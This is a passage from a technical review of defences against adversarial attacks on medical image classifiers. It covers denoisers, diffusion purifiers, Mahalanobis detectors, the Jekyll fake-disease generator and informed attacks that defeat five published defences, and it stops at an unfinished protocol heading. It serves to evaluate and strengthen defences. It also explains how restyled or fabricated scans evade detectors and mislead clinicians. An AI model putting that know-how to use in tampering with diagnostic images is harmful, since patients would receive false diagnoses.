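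The method leaves changes of texture almost untouched. It calculates each output pixel from the colour of the same input pixel and a few numbers that apply to the whole image, so it can't sharpen blurred nuclei or remove added grain. This is intentional. *A hybrid approach for stain normalisation in digital histopathological images* states that an automated method should preserve the structure and texture of the tissue.

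### Denoising

A denoising autoencoder takes a noisy image and returns a clean one. It has an encoder, which compresses the image into a smaller representation, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from it. As *A Tour of Unsupervised Deep Learning for Medical Image Analysis* (2018) explains, the developer deliberately corrupts each training image and trains the network to recover the original:

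minimise the average distance between decoder(encoder(image + noise)) and image

Random noise has no pattern that the network could store compactly, so the network learns to keep the anatomy and discard the noise.

Xue, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of Medical Image Diagnosis with Denoising Convolutional Neural Networks*, warned that a separate autoencoder also changes fine details in normal regions, and that the classifier may amplify these changes until it makes a mistake. They therefore built the autoencoder into the classifier. The encoder doubles as the classifier's early and middle layers, which learn to suppress noise, but the classifier still receives the original image. This makes it a training method more than a cleaning step. The combined network minimises

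classification error + λ_n × difference in features between the clean and noisy image + λ_a × reconstruction error

The noise consists of random values added independently to each pixel. The weights λ_n and λ_a control how much the two extra terms matter.

They tested the method against pixel attacks on images of four types of skin lesion and on chest X-rays in three categories. Each extra term improved accuracy under attack, and using both worked best. Setting λ_n to 10 or λ_a to 100 reduced accuracy on unaltered skin images, so they set λ_n to 1 and λ_a to 10. Most of the attackers in these tests had no access to the network's parameters, and attackers with that access are harder for any denoiser to defend against.

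Training an autoencoder to remove random noise does not train it to undo a smooth change of colour. If the noise changes each pixel by a random amount of up to 8 grey levels in either direction, the typical error of one pixel is about 4.6 levels. Averaging 25 neighbouring pixels reduces this to about 0.9, because the errors largely cancel out. An autoencoder does something more complex than averaging but relies on the same cancellation. If an attacker brightens every pixel by 8 levels, the average of 25 pixels is also 8 levels too bright. The image itself contains no sign of this error and may look like an ordinary clean one.

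The autoencoder preserves coherent texture for another reason. In such texture, neighbouring pixels vary together, as they do in real tissue, and training penalises the autoencoder for erasing these patterns from clean images. It might remove very fine grain that resembles its training noise. These are predictions from how the network learns, since Xue and colleagues did not test changes of style. *Comprehensive Study on Denoising of Medical Images Utilizing Neural Network Based Auto-Encoder* (2021) points to a similar gap. It began with white noise, which is independent from pixel to pixel, and recommended further work on coloured noise, which is correlated between pixels.

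A developer could train an autoencoder on restyled images instead of noisy ones. But a slide may be very pink because an attacker altered it or because the laboratory uses a lot of eosin, and the network can't always distinguish the two cases. It would be simpler to train the network to give every slide the same reference colouring, which is a form of stain normalisation.

### Purification with a diffusion model

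A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise. After a given number of noise steps, an image becomes

noisy image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise

where a starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the steps continue. During training, a network sees images at many noise levels and learns to predict the noise in them. To generate a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the noise that the network predicts.

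DiffPure (2022), the basis for many later purifiers, uses only part of this process. It adds moderate noise to a suspect image, which masks the attacker's pattern, and then removes the noise step by step. The model fills in the lost detail with what is typical of its training images. The classifier then makes its diagnosis from the new image, which resembles the input. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that this purification is random, so the same scan can produce a slightly different image, and possibly a different diagnosis, each time.

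The developer has to choose how much noise to add. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports DiffPure's accuracy at three noise levels, for a ResNet-50 classifying ImageNet photographs under a pixel attack with a budget of 4 grey levels. The first column gives the share of the full noise process that DiffPure uses.

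| Noise level | Unaltered images | Pixel attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 73.96% | 40.63% |
| 0.3 | 72.85% | 48.24% |
| 0.4 | 61.71% | 41.67% |

Cleaning at 0.2 leaves too much of the attack in place, while cleaning at 0.4 destroys so much of the picture that accuracy falls on both clean and attacked images.

### Fine detail disappears first

Any image is a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves describe broad areas of light and colour, and high-frequency waves describe edges and grain. Pei and colleagues compared clean and attacked photographs and found that pixel attacks do more damage the higher the frequency. They also showed mathematically that the added noise disrupts every frequency and that the disruption grows with each step. The balance at one frequency is

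signal-to-noise ratio = (√a × strength of the image) / (√(1 − a) × strength of the noise)

The noise is about equally strong at all frequencies, while most images are much stronger at low frequencies. Suppose that at a = 0.5, a broad pattern is 50 times as strong as the noise and a fine pattern is half as strong as the noise. The noise then outweighs the fine pattern but barely affects the broad one. At a = 0.8, the broad pattern is 100 times as strong as the noise, and the fine pattern is equal to it.

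This suggests how purification would treat a change of style, although the paper does not test one. The average colour of an image has the lowest possible frequency, so a pink cast over a whole slide should survive the noise and remain after the model rebuilds the detail. The noise should remove fine grain added by an attacker, but also real detail of the same size, including the cleared centre of a nucleus in papillary thyroid cancer. The model's replacement for that detail might not match the original.

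The paper's own purifier, FreqPure, would probably preserve even more of a colour attack. At every denoising step, it copies the strength of the low frequencies from the input image, because pixel attacks barely change them. FreqPure raised accuracy to 59.77% under the pixel attack in the table above, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 71.88%. But a style attack is designed to change the low frequencies, so FreqPure would copy the attacker's average colour back into the image.

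Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, recoloured ImageNet photographs to match 20 target pictures, cleaned the results with several purifiers and measured how far accuracy fell compared with the original colours. Accuracy fell about twice as far with three diffusion purifiers, including DiffPure, as with MAEP, their own purifier, which does not use diffusion. MAEP learns from pairs of attacked and clean images to turn attacked images into clean ones, and it changes the picture much less than the diffusion purifiers do. The recolouring was not meant to mislead the classifier, so colours chosen by an attacker would probably reduce accuracy more.

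Chen and Lu attribute the difference to the networks' training. Developers often train classifiers on randomly recoloured images but avoid this with diffusion models, which would then generate unnatural pictures. A diffusion purifier therefore shifts unfamiliar colours towards those in its training images. Since it uses only part of the noise process, it may stop partway, at an image that suits neither the purifier nor the classifier.

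The same dependence on training data could lower accuracy at a new hospital. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-type classifier was 89.45% accurate under a pixel attack when the DiffPure model had been trained on CIFAR-10, but only 69.00% accurate when the DiffPure model had been trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of small photographs.

### Attacks without a pixel budget

*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested purifiers on two attacks that are not limited to small pixel changes. AdvDiff steers a diffusion model towards generating new pictures that the classifier gets wrong. DiffAttack starts from a real photograph and alters the diffusion model's internal representation of it. Both attacks can change an image in coherent ways that a limit on pixel changes would rule out, though neither is style transfer.

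Their own purifier first blurs the image by replacing each pixel with the average of its neighbours. A diffusion model built to sharpen low-quality pictures then restores the detail in 15 steps. The method is called gradient-free because it doesn't need to compute at each step how to keep the result close to the input. The table shows accuracy under attack, with a range for the four earlier diffusion purifiers, including DiffPure. The last column shows the results after the sharpening model was trained further on blurred and attacked images.

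| Attack and dataset | Earlier purifiers | Blur and sharpening | With further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff, CIFAR-10 | 21.6–26.7% | 34.0% | 37.7% |
| AdvDiff, ImageNet | 24.8–26.7% | 42.2% | 43.1% |
| DiffAttack, ImageNet | 59.2–62.3% | 65.5% | 66.4% |
| Pixel noise, CIFAR-10 | 70.5–75.5% | 82.0% | 85.6% |
| Pixel noise, ImageNet | 42.9–68.8% | 69.8% | 71.1% |

Even after the best purifier had cleaned them, the classifier mislabelled more than half of the AdvDiff images. Dai and colleagues explain that these images come from the same kind of model that the earlier purifiers use, so the purifier detects nothing unusual to remove. DiffAttack images stay closer to a real photograph, and the attack behaves more like pixel noise. A restyled scan may cause the same problem as AdvDiff if the purifier has learned from images with many stains or scanner settings, because the attacker's colouring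 could then look like ordinary variation.

The blur also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. On ImageNet photographs, accuracy was 75.28% with a 3 × 5 pixel filter and 68.31% with a 7 × 7 filter, and the larger filter gave no better protection. A pathologist who needs fine detail inside a nucleus would have reason to object to even the small filter.

### Time per image

Purification has to run on every image the hospital wants to protect. Dai and colleagues timed the purification of one 256 × 256 pixel ImageNet photograph on consumer graphics cards. DiffPure took 13.3 seconds, and the slowest of the four earlier methods took 146.1 seconds. Their own method took 1.1 seconds. Using only four sharpening steps reduced this to 0.4 seconds but lowered accuracy under attack by about two percentage points.

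These times matter most in pathology. Patients in the STRAP experiment had about 1,000 tiles each. If each tile took as long as one of these photographs, DiffPure would need about 3.7 hours per patient and the faster method about 18 minutes. A hospital could shorten the wait by dividing the work among several graphics cards, which it would have to pay for.

For larger images, *Fragile by Design* (2025) describes running DiffPure on overlapping squares of 256 × 256 pixels. An X-ray of 2,048 × 2,048 pixels needs 225 squares if neighbours overlap by half. At the same speeds, cleaning them all takes about 50 minutes with DiffPure or four minutes with the faster method. Many classifiers work on a much smaller copy of the X-ray, which would need only one pass.

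### Lesions that the model removes or invents

A diffusion model replaces lost detail with what is typical of its training images. If most of those images show healthy tissue, it may replace a small lesion with healthy-looking tissue. It could also make a harmless irregularity look like disease. CycleGAN, another kind of generator, learned to remove and add signs of disease in Becker and colleagues' mammograms, but it learned from separate collections of healthy and diseased images.

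Purification caused related errors in experiments on photographs. In Chen and Lu's tests on unaltered photographs, DiffPure visibly changed the texture of a kiwi, some bread and a strawberry. The purified photographs had an average structural similarity to the originals of 0.73, compared with 0.93 for MAEP. Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, found that a region refilled by their model could match the surrounding texture but still be "semantically incorrect", meaning it showed the wrong thing. Repeated passes over the region, or a faster substitute for them, made it consistent with its surroundings, but that consistency could itself be an error if the region contained a tumour.

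*Divide and Conquer* also adds the most noise where the classifier's attention is highest, because an attack does the most harm there. In a medical image, that region is often the lesion, so purification could change it. None of these experiments measured how often that happens.

*Semantic denoising autoencoders for retinal optical coherence tomography* (2019) describes a possible safeguard for denoisers. The study used 84,484 cross-sectional retinal scans from 4,657 patients. A classifier first learned to recognise three retinal conditions and healthy eyes. The autoencoder was then penalised during training when the classifier could no longer recognise the correct condition in the cleaned scan. The same penalty could help a purifier preserve signs of disease, but it protects only the signs the classifier uses and the conditions in its training data.

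If cleaning damages images, it mostly affects patients whose images nobody has attacked. In Chen and Lu's comparison, a ResNet-50 correctly classified 80.85% of unaltered photographs without a defence and about 70% with DiffPure. Under a pixel attack, DiffPure raised accuracy from 0% to about 67%. On these figures, purifying every image would reduce total errors only if more than about 14% of them were attacked. For MAEP, which lost less accuracy on unaltered photographs, the threshold is about 4%. The DiffPure figures come from earlier work, so the comparison is rough, and a hospital would not treat a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally serious. But purifying every scan is hard to justify if attacks are rare.

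Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their purified images can be relatively low in quality and recommend using them mainly to detect attacks. The program would compare the classifier's predictions for the original and purified images, and a clinician would still read the original.

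## Detecting altered images and referring them to a clinician

A hospital can try to detect an altered image and leave the diagnosis to a person, instead of trying to repair the image. Dong and colleagues describe detection as a yes-or-no classification, separate from the diagnosis. The detector computes a score for each image, and if the score exceeds a threshold, the program withholds its diagnosis and sends the image to a clinician.

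Referral suits style attacks well, because a clinician would by definition still diagnose the restyled image correctly. The hard part is choosing which images to refer. Medical researchers have mostly tested detectors on pixel noise, and sometimes on unfamiliar objects such as pacemakers or on images with an invented disease. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence of how well detectors would catch restyled images.

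### Fitting a Gaussian to clean images

A detector can learn what clean images look like without training on attacked ones. Li and Zhu, in *Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Medical Images*, built such a detector for a DenseNet-121 classifier that identifies 14 findings on chest X-rays. They passed clean training X-rays through the trained classifier and recorded the 1,024 outputs of the last layer before the final scores. They fitted a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, to these outputs.

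The Gaussian has an average μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each output varies and which outputs rise and fall together. For a new image with outputs y, the detector computes how improbable y is. Apart from constants, this depends on the squared Mahalanobis distance:

distance = (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)

Suppose two outputs have a correlation of 0.9 and each is measured in standard deviations from its average. If both are one standard deviation above average, the distance is about 1.05. If one is one standard deviation above and the other is one below, the distance is 20, because outputs that usually move together have moved in opposite directions.

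Li and Zhu set the threshold so that 95% of the clean training images passed. They tested the detector on 1,000 clean X-rays and 1,000 copies with pixel noise. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of attacks caught and has a maximum of 1. The detector scored 0.975 against three multi-step attacks by someone with full access to the classifier. A detector that caught every attack but wrongly flagged 50 clean images would score almost the same. Attacks designed on a substitute network were harder to detect, with scores from 0.903 to 0.958. According to Li and Zhu, this is because such noise disturbs the real classifier's features less.

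A single Gaussian works badly if the diagnoses form separate clusters. Its mean may lie in the empty space between them, so the detector would treat an image there as typical. A common remedy is to fit one Gaussian per diagnosis and use the image's distance to the nearest one.

Li, Pan and Zhu (2020), in *Defending against adversarial attacks on medical imaging AI system, classification or detection?*, extended this approach by allowing several Gaussians per diagnosis. They worked with cross-sectional scans of the retina and also trained the classifier on pixel noise, so the detector had to catch only what the classifier couldn't handle. Their harm score for the whole system counted wrong diagnoses and wrongly rejected clean images as equally harmful. Against noise of about 1.3 grey levels, adding the detector barely reduced the score, from 0.223 to 0.215. At twice that noise level, the score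 fell from 0.912 to 0.450. A hospital would probably consider an unnecessary referral less serious than a wrong diagnosis, but it would still have to pay for the clinician's time.

### Why pixel noise was easy to detect

An early study suggested that attacks on medical images are easy to detect. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma and colleagues attacked classifiers for retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin images with four kinds of pixel noise. They trained simple detectors on the classifiers' features for clean and attacked images. A detector that used the features directly had an AUROC above 0.98 in every test. On photographs of everyday subjects, comparable detectors often stayed below 0.80 against some of the same attacks.

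Ma and colleagues explained the difference with maps of where each network responded. On clean medical images, the response was simple and often covered only a small region. Noise over the whole image shifted the response from the lesion to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which made the features look unusual. On photographs, the response usually moved to another part of the same object, such as from a cat's ear to its face.

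Restyling may not leave such an obvious trace. It also changes the whole image, but the changes often resemble differences between real scanners and laboratories, which the classifier may have seen in training. If making a slide slightly pinker moves a healthy sample into the middle of the tumour cluster, a detector will find nothing unusual in the last hidden layer. Ma and colleagues warned that attacks concentrated on diseased regions might produce features that a detector can't distinguish from normal ones. *Medical Aegis* (2021) reports that informed attackers have also bypassed several detectors of this type.

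Strong restyling should be easier to detect. Almost any colour statistic would flag a tissue slide recoloured to match a seascape. Restyled images are harder to detect when they fool the classifier but could plausibly have come from another clinic.

### Measuring the style itself

A detector can measure style more directly by using the channel statistics that AdaIN replaces. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, averaged each feature map over all positions to get one mean per channel, then fitted a Gaussian to these means for each diagnosis. Adding each channel's standard deviation would cover the other statistic that AdaIN replaces.

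In the earlier AdaIN example, restyling raised a channel's mean from 2 to 5. If the means of clean images typically vary by 0.5 around 2, the restyled image differs from the average by six times that amount and should trigger an alarm. An attacker who lowers the stylisation coefficient α to 0.25 raises the mean to only about 2.75. That is 1.5 times the typical variation, a difference common among clean images. Such a weak change may still fool some classifiers but not others. A channel's mean also depends on content, as in the honeycombing example, so the detector may flag an unaltered image from a patient with an unusual disease.

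On tissue slides, a detector could use the stain vectors and dye amounts that Macenko's method estimates. Hong's budgets for CASA suggest that choosing a threshold would be hard. A threshold set at the budget for dye direction would cause few false alarms, but it would miss every change in dye direction that CASA's search can make. A stricter threshold would catch more of these changes but also flag more ordinary slides. It would still miss added grain, which hardly affects the dye estimates.

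### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Other detectors flag any image unlike the training data, whatever the cause. The simplest flags an image when the classifier's highest predicted probability is low, but it misses attacks that make the classifier assign a high probability to the wrong class. Another uses an autoencoder trained on normal images and flags any image that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly. It may miss smooth colour changes for the same reason that denoising fails to remove them.

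Anthony and Kamnitsas compared several detectors on chest X-rays. They trained a ResNet18 to recognise fluid around the lungs, using only images without pacemakers or other devices, and tested whether the detectors flagged images with pacemakers. In a second experiment, they trained the network on X-rays of men and used X-rays of women as the unfamiliar images. The table gives the AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar images.

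| Detector | Unseen pacemakers | Unseen sex |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.584 | 0.570 |
| Low confidence, three networks | 0.597 | 0.583 |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 0.571 | 0.556 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers except the last hidden one | 0.714 | 0.703 |
| Mahalanobis, best single layer | 0.751 | 0.722 |

Detection at the last hidden layer, where Li and Zhu caught nearly all the pixel noise, was little better than guessing. This may be partly because a network's last layers keep mainly the information that matters for its diagnosis. The best layer for detection also differed between pacemakers and sex, and between the grey squares and white rings that the researchers added to X-rays in further tests. A hospital would therefore need to know what kind of problem to expect before it could choose the best layer.

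Anthony and Kamnitsas therefore put a separate detector in each of four parts of the network and flagged an image if any of them did. With thresholds tuned on pacemakers and sex, this method scored 71.4%, averaging the share of unfamiliar images caught and the share of familiar images passed, compared with 68.1% for the best single weighted score. They describe the 71.4% as an upper bound because a real hospital couldn't tune the thresholds this way. Using several detectors can also produce more false alarms. If four independent detectors each flag 5% of clean images, together they flag about 18.5%.

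A change of colour or grain might be easiest to detect in the early layers, which respond to simple patterns. Anthony and Kamnitsas did not test this, since their experiments involved no change of scanner, stain or texture.

### Jekyll: images with an invented disease

Referring an image to a clinician works only if the image still shows the patient's true condition. In *Jekyll*, Mangaokar, Pu and colleagues (2021) used image translation to give a patient's chest X-ray or retinal photograph the signs of a disease chosen by the attacker. They call the disease "style" and the patient's identity "content", which is not how either word is normally used. Jekyll can enlarge the heart on an X-ray while keeping the ribs recognisable as that patient's. Like the CycleGAN mammograms described earlier, these images change the apparent diagnosis, whereas restyling is meant to leave the signs of disease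 unchanged.

Jekyll extends CycleGAN with two penalties, one for failing to produce the disease and one for changing the patient's identity. A separate classifier detected an enlarged heart in 82.8% of the fakes meant to show one, compared with 45.2% under CycleGAN's usual penalties alone. It detected fluid around the lungs in 95.7% of the fakes meant to show it, and advanced diabetic eye disease in every fake meant to show that. Another network matched 88.4% to 95.2% of the fakes to the right patient.

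Three physicians then read 150 chest X-rays without knowing that some were fake. The majority saw an enlarged heart in 80% of the 50 fakes and in 88% of the 50 real cases. When Mangaokar and colleagues asked the physicians to separate real images from fake ones, the majority was right for 47% of the images, compared with 50% for guessing. The physicians were hospital residents rather than radiologists, and the researchers had selected diseased images in which the classifier detected clear signs of disease. Even so, a clinician who received one of these fakes would probably confirm the false diagnosis.

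Mangaokar and colleagues also tested two detectors. One learned the colour statistics of 232 real retinal photographs and flagged images that differed from them. It distinguished real from fake retinal photographs with 60.1% accuracy, and it can't be used on X-rays, which have no colour. The other, MesoNet, was trained on real images and Jekyll's fakes. Its accuracy was 99.4% on X-rays and 98.1% on retinal photographs.

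MesoNet's accuracy depended on having been trained on images from the same generator. When the researchers changed how they trained Jekyll, without using MesoNet, the existing detector's accuracy fell to 56.8% on X-rays and 83.4% on retinal photographs. It detected only 6% of the fake X-rays. Labelling every X-ray real would have been about 54% accurate, if the test set had the same mix of real and fake images as before. A detector trained on AdaIN's output could fail in the same way against another style-transfer method, or against a plain colour adjustment that leaves no generator traces.

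### An honest image from a new scanner

An unfamiliar style doesn't prove that anyone has tampered with an image. In *Out of Distribution Detection and Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Uwimana and Senanayake (2021) used a Mahalanobis score to flag both attacked and unfamiliar blood-cell images given to a malaria classifier. The unfamiliar images came from a different malaria collection, according to *A Survey on Adversarial Deep Learning Robustness in Medical Image Analysis* (Apostolidis and Papakostas, 2021). Flagging them counted as a success in the experiment, but in a clinic that produces similar images, the software would be rejecting unaltered images of malaria.

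Li and Zhu based their detector partly on the assumption that medical images are highly standardised in position and exposure. A new scanner can immediately break that assumption. For example, a detector might use one style measurement and flag the highest 5% of clean values, which begin 1.64 standard deviations above the mean. If a new scanner raises every value by two standard deviations, the detector flags about 64% of its images. An attacker who raises one image's value by the same amount produces the same score, so the detector can't distinguish tampering from a change of equipment by this measurement alone.

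An alarm about an unaltered image can still be useful. The classifier trained in Nijmegen did poorly on unaltered slides from Utrecht, so sending those slides to a pathologist would have been sensible. Li and Zhu found a slight effect of this kind. Their classifier's AUROC was 0.817 on clean X-rays without a detector, and 0.820 on the images that passed the detector in a mixture of clean and attacked X-rays. The detector may have also rejected clean images that the classifier was likely to get wrong, but the difference is small enough to be chance. A department should treat an alarm as a warning that the diagnosis may be unreliable, and look for other evidence before suspecting an attack.

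### Five thousand false alarms

False alarms become a bigger problem when attacks are rare. Suppose that a department processes 100,000 images, that an attacker has altered 10 of them, and that the detector catches all 10 but also flags 5% of clean images:

false alarms = 0.05 × 99,990 ≈ 5,000

share of alarms that are real = 10 / (10 + 5,000) ≈ 0.2%

At two minutes per image, checking these alarms would take about 167 hours. Clinicians who have dismissed hundreds of false alarms in a row may also dismiss a real one.

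The usual test results don't show this problem. Half of the images in Li and Zhu's test were attacked, and at that proportion about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. AUROC doesn't show the problem either, because it compares pairs of attacked and clean images regardless of how common each kind is. For half of the department's alarms to be real, the detector would have to catch all 10 attacks and flag only about one clean image in 10,000. A test with 1,000 clean images is far too small to measure such a low rate.

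If a new scanner supplies 20,000 of the 100,000 images and the detector flags 64% of that scanner's images, false alarms rise to about 16,800 in total, and only 0.06% of all alarms are real.

### What a department can do with the alarms

If clinicians already read every image, they don't need to read the flagged ones twice. The software can hide its diagnosis for those images until the clinician has recorded one, so that a software error doesn't influence the reading. This adds little work, even with 5,000 false alarms. Hiding the diagnosis helps much less where the software reads images alone, or where its score determines which patients wait.

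The department can also count the alarms across a batch of images. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a scanner that produces 200 images a day should cause about 10 alarms, and the count would typically vary by about three by chance. Thirty alarms in one day would justify checking for a software update, a new batch of dye or large-scale tampering. But a single altered image adds at most one alarm, so this check would not reveal an attack on one patient.

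A detector is more sensitive to individual images when it compares each one with past images from the same scanner. Suppose a style measurement averages 2 on one scanner and 6 on another, with a standard deviation of 1 on each. If both scanners supply equally many images, the combined data have an average of 4 and a standard deviation of about 2.2. The detector would flag an image from the first scanner with a value of 5 if it used that scanner's baseline, because the value is three standard deviations above the scanner's average, but not if it used the combined baseline, where the value is less than half a standard deviation above average.

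A new scanner has no earlier images to serve as a baseline, so the department would first need to collect trusted images, perhaps of a test object as well as of patients. Clinicians could read every image from that scanner until the baseline is ready. The program must also rely on a label that identifies the scanner that produced each image, and an attacker who can change that label could choose a more favourable baseline.

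To shorten the list, the program could recolour each flagged image to match a reference and classify it again. Clinicians would first review the images whose diagnosis changes. If the diagnosis changed for one in ten false alarms, this first group would contain about 500 false alarms. It would also contain the 10 attacked images only if recolouring undid the attack, which is plausible for a change of dye but unlikely for added grain. For a suspicious tissue slide, the laboratory can also rescan the glass and compare the new image with the one on file.

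## Testing a defence against an informed attacker

Researchers usually test a new defence with standard attacks that predate it. These attacks alter an image until the classifier gets it wrong. They are not designed to evade a detector, so if the hospital also runs one, it may catch nearly all the altered images. An adaptive attack is designed by someone who knows the defence, and it succeeds only if the image passes every part of the defence and the classifier still gets the diagnosis wrong.

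A test with one attack can only put an upper limit on a defence's strength:

accuracy under attack ≤ the lowest accuracy under any attack tried so far

If a classifier is 80% accurate under one attack and 30% accurate under another, its worst-case accuracy is at most 30%. Further tests may lower that limit but can't raise it. Leaving out the attack aimed at the defence can therefore make the defence look much stronger than it is.

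A defence can also look strong because it disrupts the attacker's search. Most searches follow the slope of the classifier's error, and some defences flatten or distort that slope without removing the harmful changes. The usual search then fails where a different one would succeed. The stylised defence of Naseer and colleagues scored highly under a 100-step attack, but it still warrants caution because extra steps may not help a search that is going in the wrong direction.

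### Five medical defences

*The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging* (Levy, Amit and colleagues, 2022) tested five published defences against attackers who took the defence into account. All the attacks used pixel noise, with the same size limits as in the original papers. The table shows accuracy for the classification tasks.

| Defence | Images | No attack | Original attack | Informed attack |
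|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature detector (Li and Zhu) | Chest X-rays | 95.2% | 90.4% | 4% |
| Ensemble of several networks | CT of lung nodules | 84.7% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Built-in denoiser (Xue and colleagues) | Chest X-rays | 85.5% | 43.2% | 3% |
| Extra layers meant to dampen an attack | Chest X-rays | 84.6% | 50% | 22.9% |
| Adversarial training with a detector (Li, Pan and Zhu) | Chest X-rays | 79.5% | 45.4% | 19.4% |
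| The same | Retinal scans | 99% | 52.1% | 14.1% |

The rows are not fully comparable, because the accuracy for Li, Pan and Zhu's defence is 100% minus their harm score, which also counts clean images that the detector rejects. But every defence did far worse against the informed attacker. The ensemble had seemed almost unaffected by the original attack, which reduced undefended networks to 0% accuracy, but it failed on every image against the informed attacker. The extra layers did not help even against the original attack, under which the network was 62.3% accurate without them.

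Levy and colleagues rebuilt all five defences. For the ensemble and the extra layers, they used different networks from the inventors' because the original designs performed poorly on their images, so those two results are less certain to apply to the published systems. For the others, they kept the original architecture and report that the original attacks gave results similar to the published ones. The denoiser's inventors claimed protection only against attackers without access to the network's parameters, and Levy and colleagues kept to that condition when they reduced accuracy to 3%.

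They advise researchers to attack their own defences and publish the results, and hospitals to rely more on network security and digital signatures.

### What this means for style attacks

None of these experiments changed an image's style, so their figures don't apply to style-transfer attacks. They do show that a high score against an old attack is little evidence that a defence will withstand an attack designed for it, and this applies to style transfer too because the reasoning doesn't depend on pixel noise. For example, a stain normaliser that corrects ordinary differences between laboratories may fail on a slide that someone has coloured with the normaliser in mind.

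It is less clear whether an informed style attack would do as much damage as informed noise. A style attacker can make larger changes than a pixel budget allows, but has fewer values to adjust. A noise attack can separately change each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image, while a change of dye involves only a handful of numbers. Such a restriction can matter. When the attacker had full access to the network, the bias-field attack on chest X-rays succeeded far less often than most noise attacks. A defence might therefore hold up better against an informed style attacker than it did against informed noise, but this needs to be tested.

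### A detector from 2026

The inventors of the five defences do not seem to have published a reply by October 2026, and new medical defences are still published without an adaptive test. One example is the detector in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026), which adds weak random noise to each image and checks how much the classifier's output changes. The output for a clean image should barely change, but the noise tends to disrupt an attacker's computed pattern and move the output for an attacked image back towards the original diagnosis.

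They tested it with four standard pixel attacks on chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs, using three networks. On average it caught 94.8% of attacked images and flagged 3.0% of clean ones. They conclude that nobody can craft an adaptive attack against it, but report no attempt to craft one. They argue that an attack would have to survive random noise, which they consider difficult. However, Levy and colleagues mention earlier work that made adversarial noise robust to interference, so the claim needs a test.

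The choice of images also affected the score. In the main test, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska left out images that the classifier had already misclassified and images on which the attack had failed. The detector then caught an average of 99.1% of attacked chest X-rays for one network. When they counted all 624 test images for the same network, it caught 86.1%. The lower figure isn't necessarily the better measure, because it includes failed attacks, and missing those harms nobody. Readers need to know which images each test counted before they can compare two detectors.

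A style attack might evade this detector without any adaptation. As with purification, the added noise would not remove a colour cast over the whole slide. If the cast causes the wrong diagnosis, that diagnosis may well stay the same after the noise is added, and the detector would classify the image as clean because the output is stable.

### Attacks transferred from another model

Pixel-noise experiments by Bortsova and colleagues show that how well an attack transfers from a substitute network to its target depends heavily on the architecture and pretraining of the two networks. On retinal photographs, the attack reduced the target's AUROC from 0.94 to 0.00 when both networks had the same architecture and were pretrained on ImageNet. When the architectures differed, the AUROC fell to 0.24. When the networks had the same architecture but no pretraining, it fell from 0.86 to 0.44.

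Pretraining made networks easier to attack on retinal photographs but harder to attack on slides of lymph nodes. On the slides, the AUROC started at 0.87 with or without pretraining, and fell to 0.61 with it and 0.41 without it. Testing only one of these image types would have led a team to the wrong conclusion about the other.

The strength of the attack also depends on the data used to train the attacker's substitute model. For the retinal networks without pretraining, the target's AUROC under attack was 0.44 when the substitute was trained on the same images as the target, 0.56 with an equal number of other images, and 0.75 with half as many. If a developer tests a defence only with a poor substitute, the defence may seem more effective than it is because the attack is weak.

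*Beyond Attack Success Rate* tested 3,500 combinations of images, networks, attacks and budgets. Attacks transferred between CNNs succeeded on 52.8% of chest X-rays and 95.4% of skin images. Attacks transferred between transformers succeeded on every chest X-ray, so X-ray classifiers looked much safer than skin classifiers only in the CNN tests.

These percentages may overstate how well the attack works. The researchers used networks trained on ImageNet and did not train them further on the medical tasks. They counted every image that a network misclassified after the attack as a success, so the success rate may include many images that the network would have misclassified anyway. That would explain why average transfer success from one CNN to another stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% even when the budget was 16 times as large.

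### Why the verdict changes with the test

Even when the attacker has full access to the target, which network looks most robust can depend on the test images and the measure. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues attacked networks of the same design, each trained on a different public collection of chest X-rays. The noise changed each pixel by at most one grey level. The table's first three columns of figures show how often each network's most probable disease was still correct, for test images from three collections. The last column shows how much the network's three most probable diseases overlapped with the three in the reference labels.

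| Trained on | NIH images | CheXpert images | PadChest images | NIH images, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.8% | 34.4% | 3.3% | 21.4% |
| PadChest | 8.3% | 11.8% | 12.1% | 34.9% |
| MIMIC | 8.2% | 5.7% | 17.5% | 27.9% |
| CheXpert | 1.6% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 6.3% |

The network trained on NIH images looked best on two collections and poor on the third. On NIH images, the PadChest network did better than it when the score counted three diseases instead of one. The ranking of two architectures also changed with the score. On CheXpert images, a DenseNet-121 did better than a ResNet-50 by the single-disease score (5.6% against 2.6%) but worse by the three-disease score (19.1% against 30.9%).

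The attacker's aim matters as well. Ghamizi and colleagues also ran attacks that pushed the network towards diseases that rarely occur alongside the one it originally predicted. The NIH network's accuracy on NIH images then fell from 13.8% to 2.7%.

Few earlier studies could have revealed such differences. Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed 16 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on chest X-ray classifiers. All used a single collection of X-rays, nine used a single architecture and only two tested strong defences.

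### A protocol for style defences

No published study seems to have put a medical style defence through a complete set of tests. A reasonable set has six parts:

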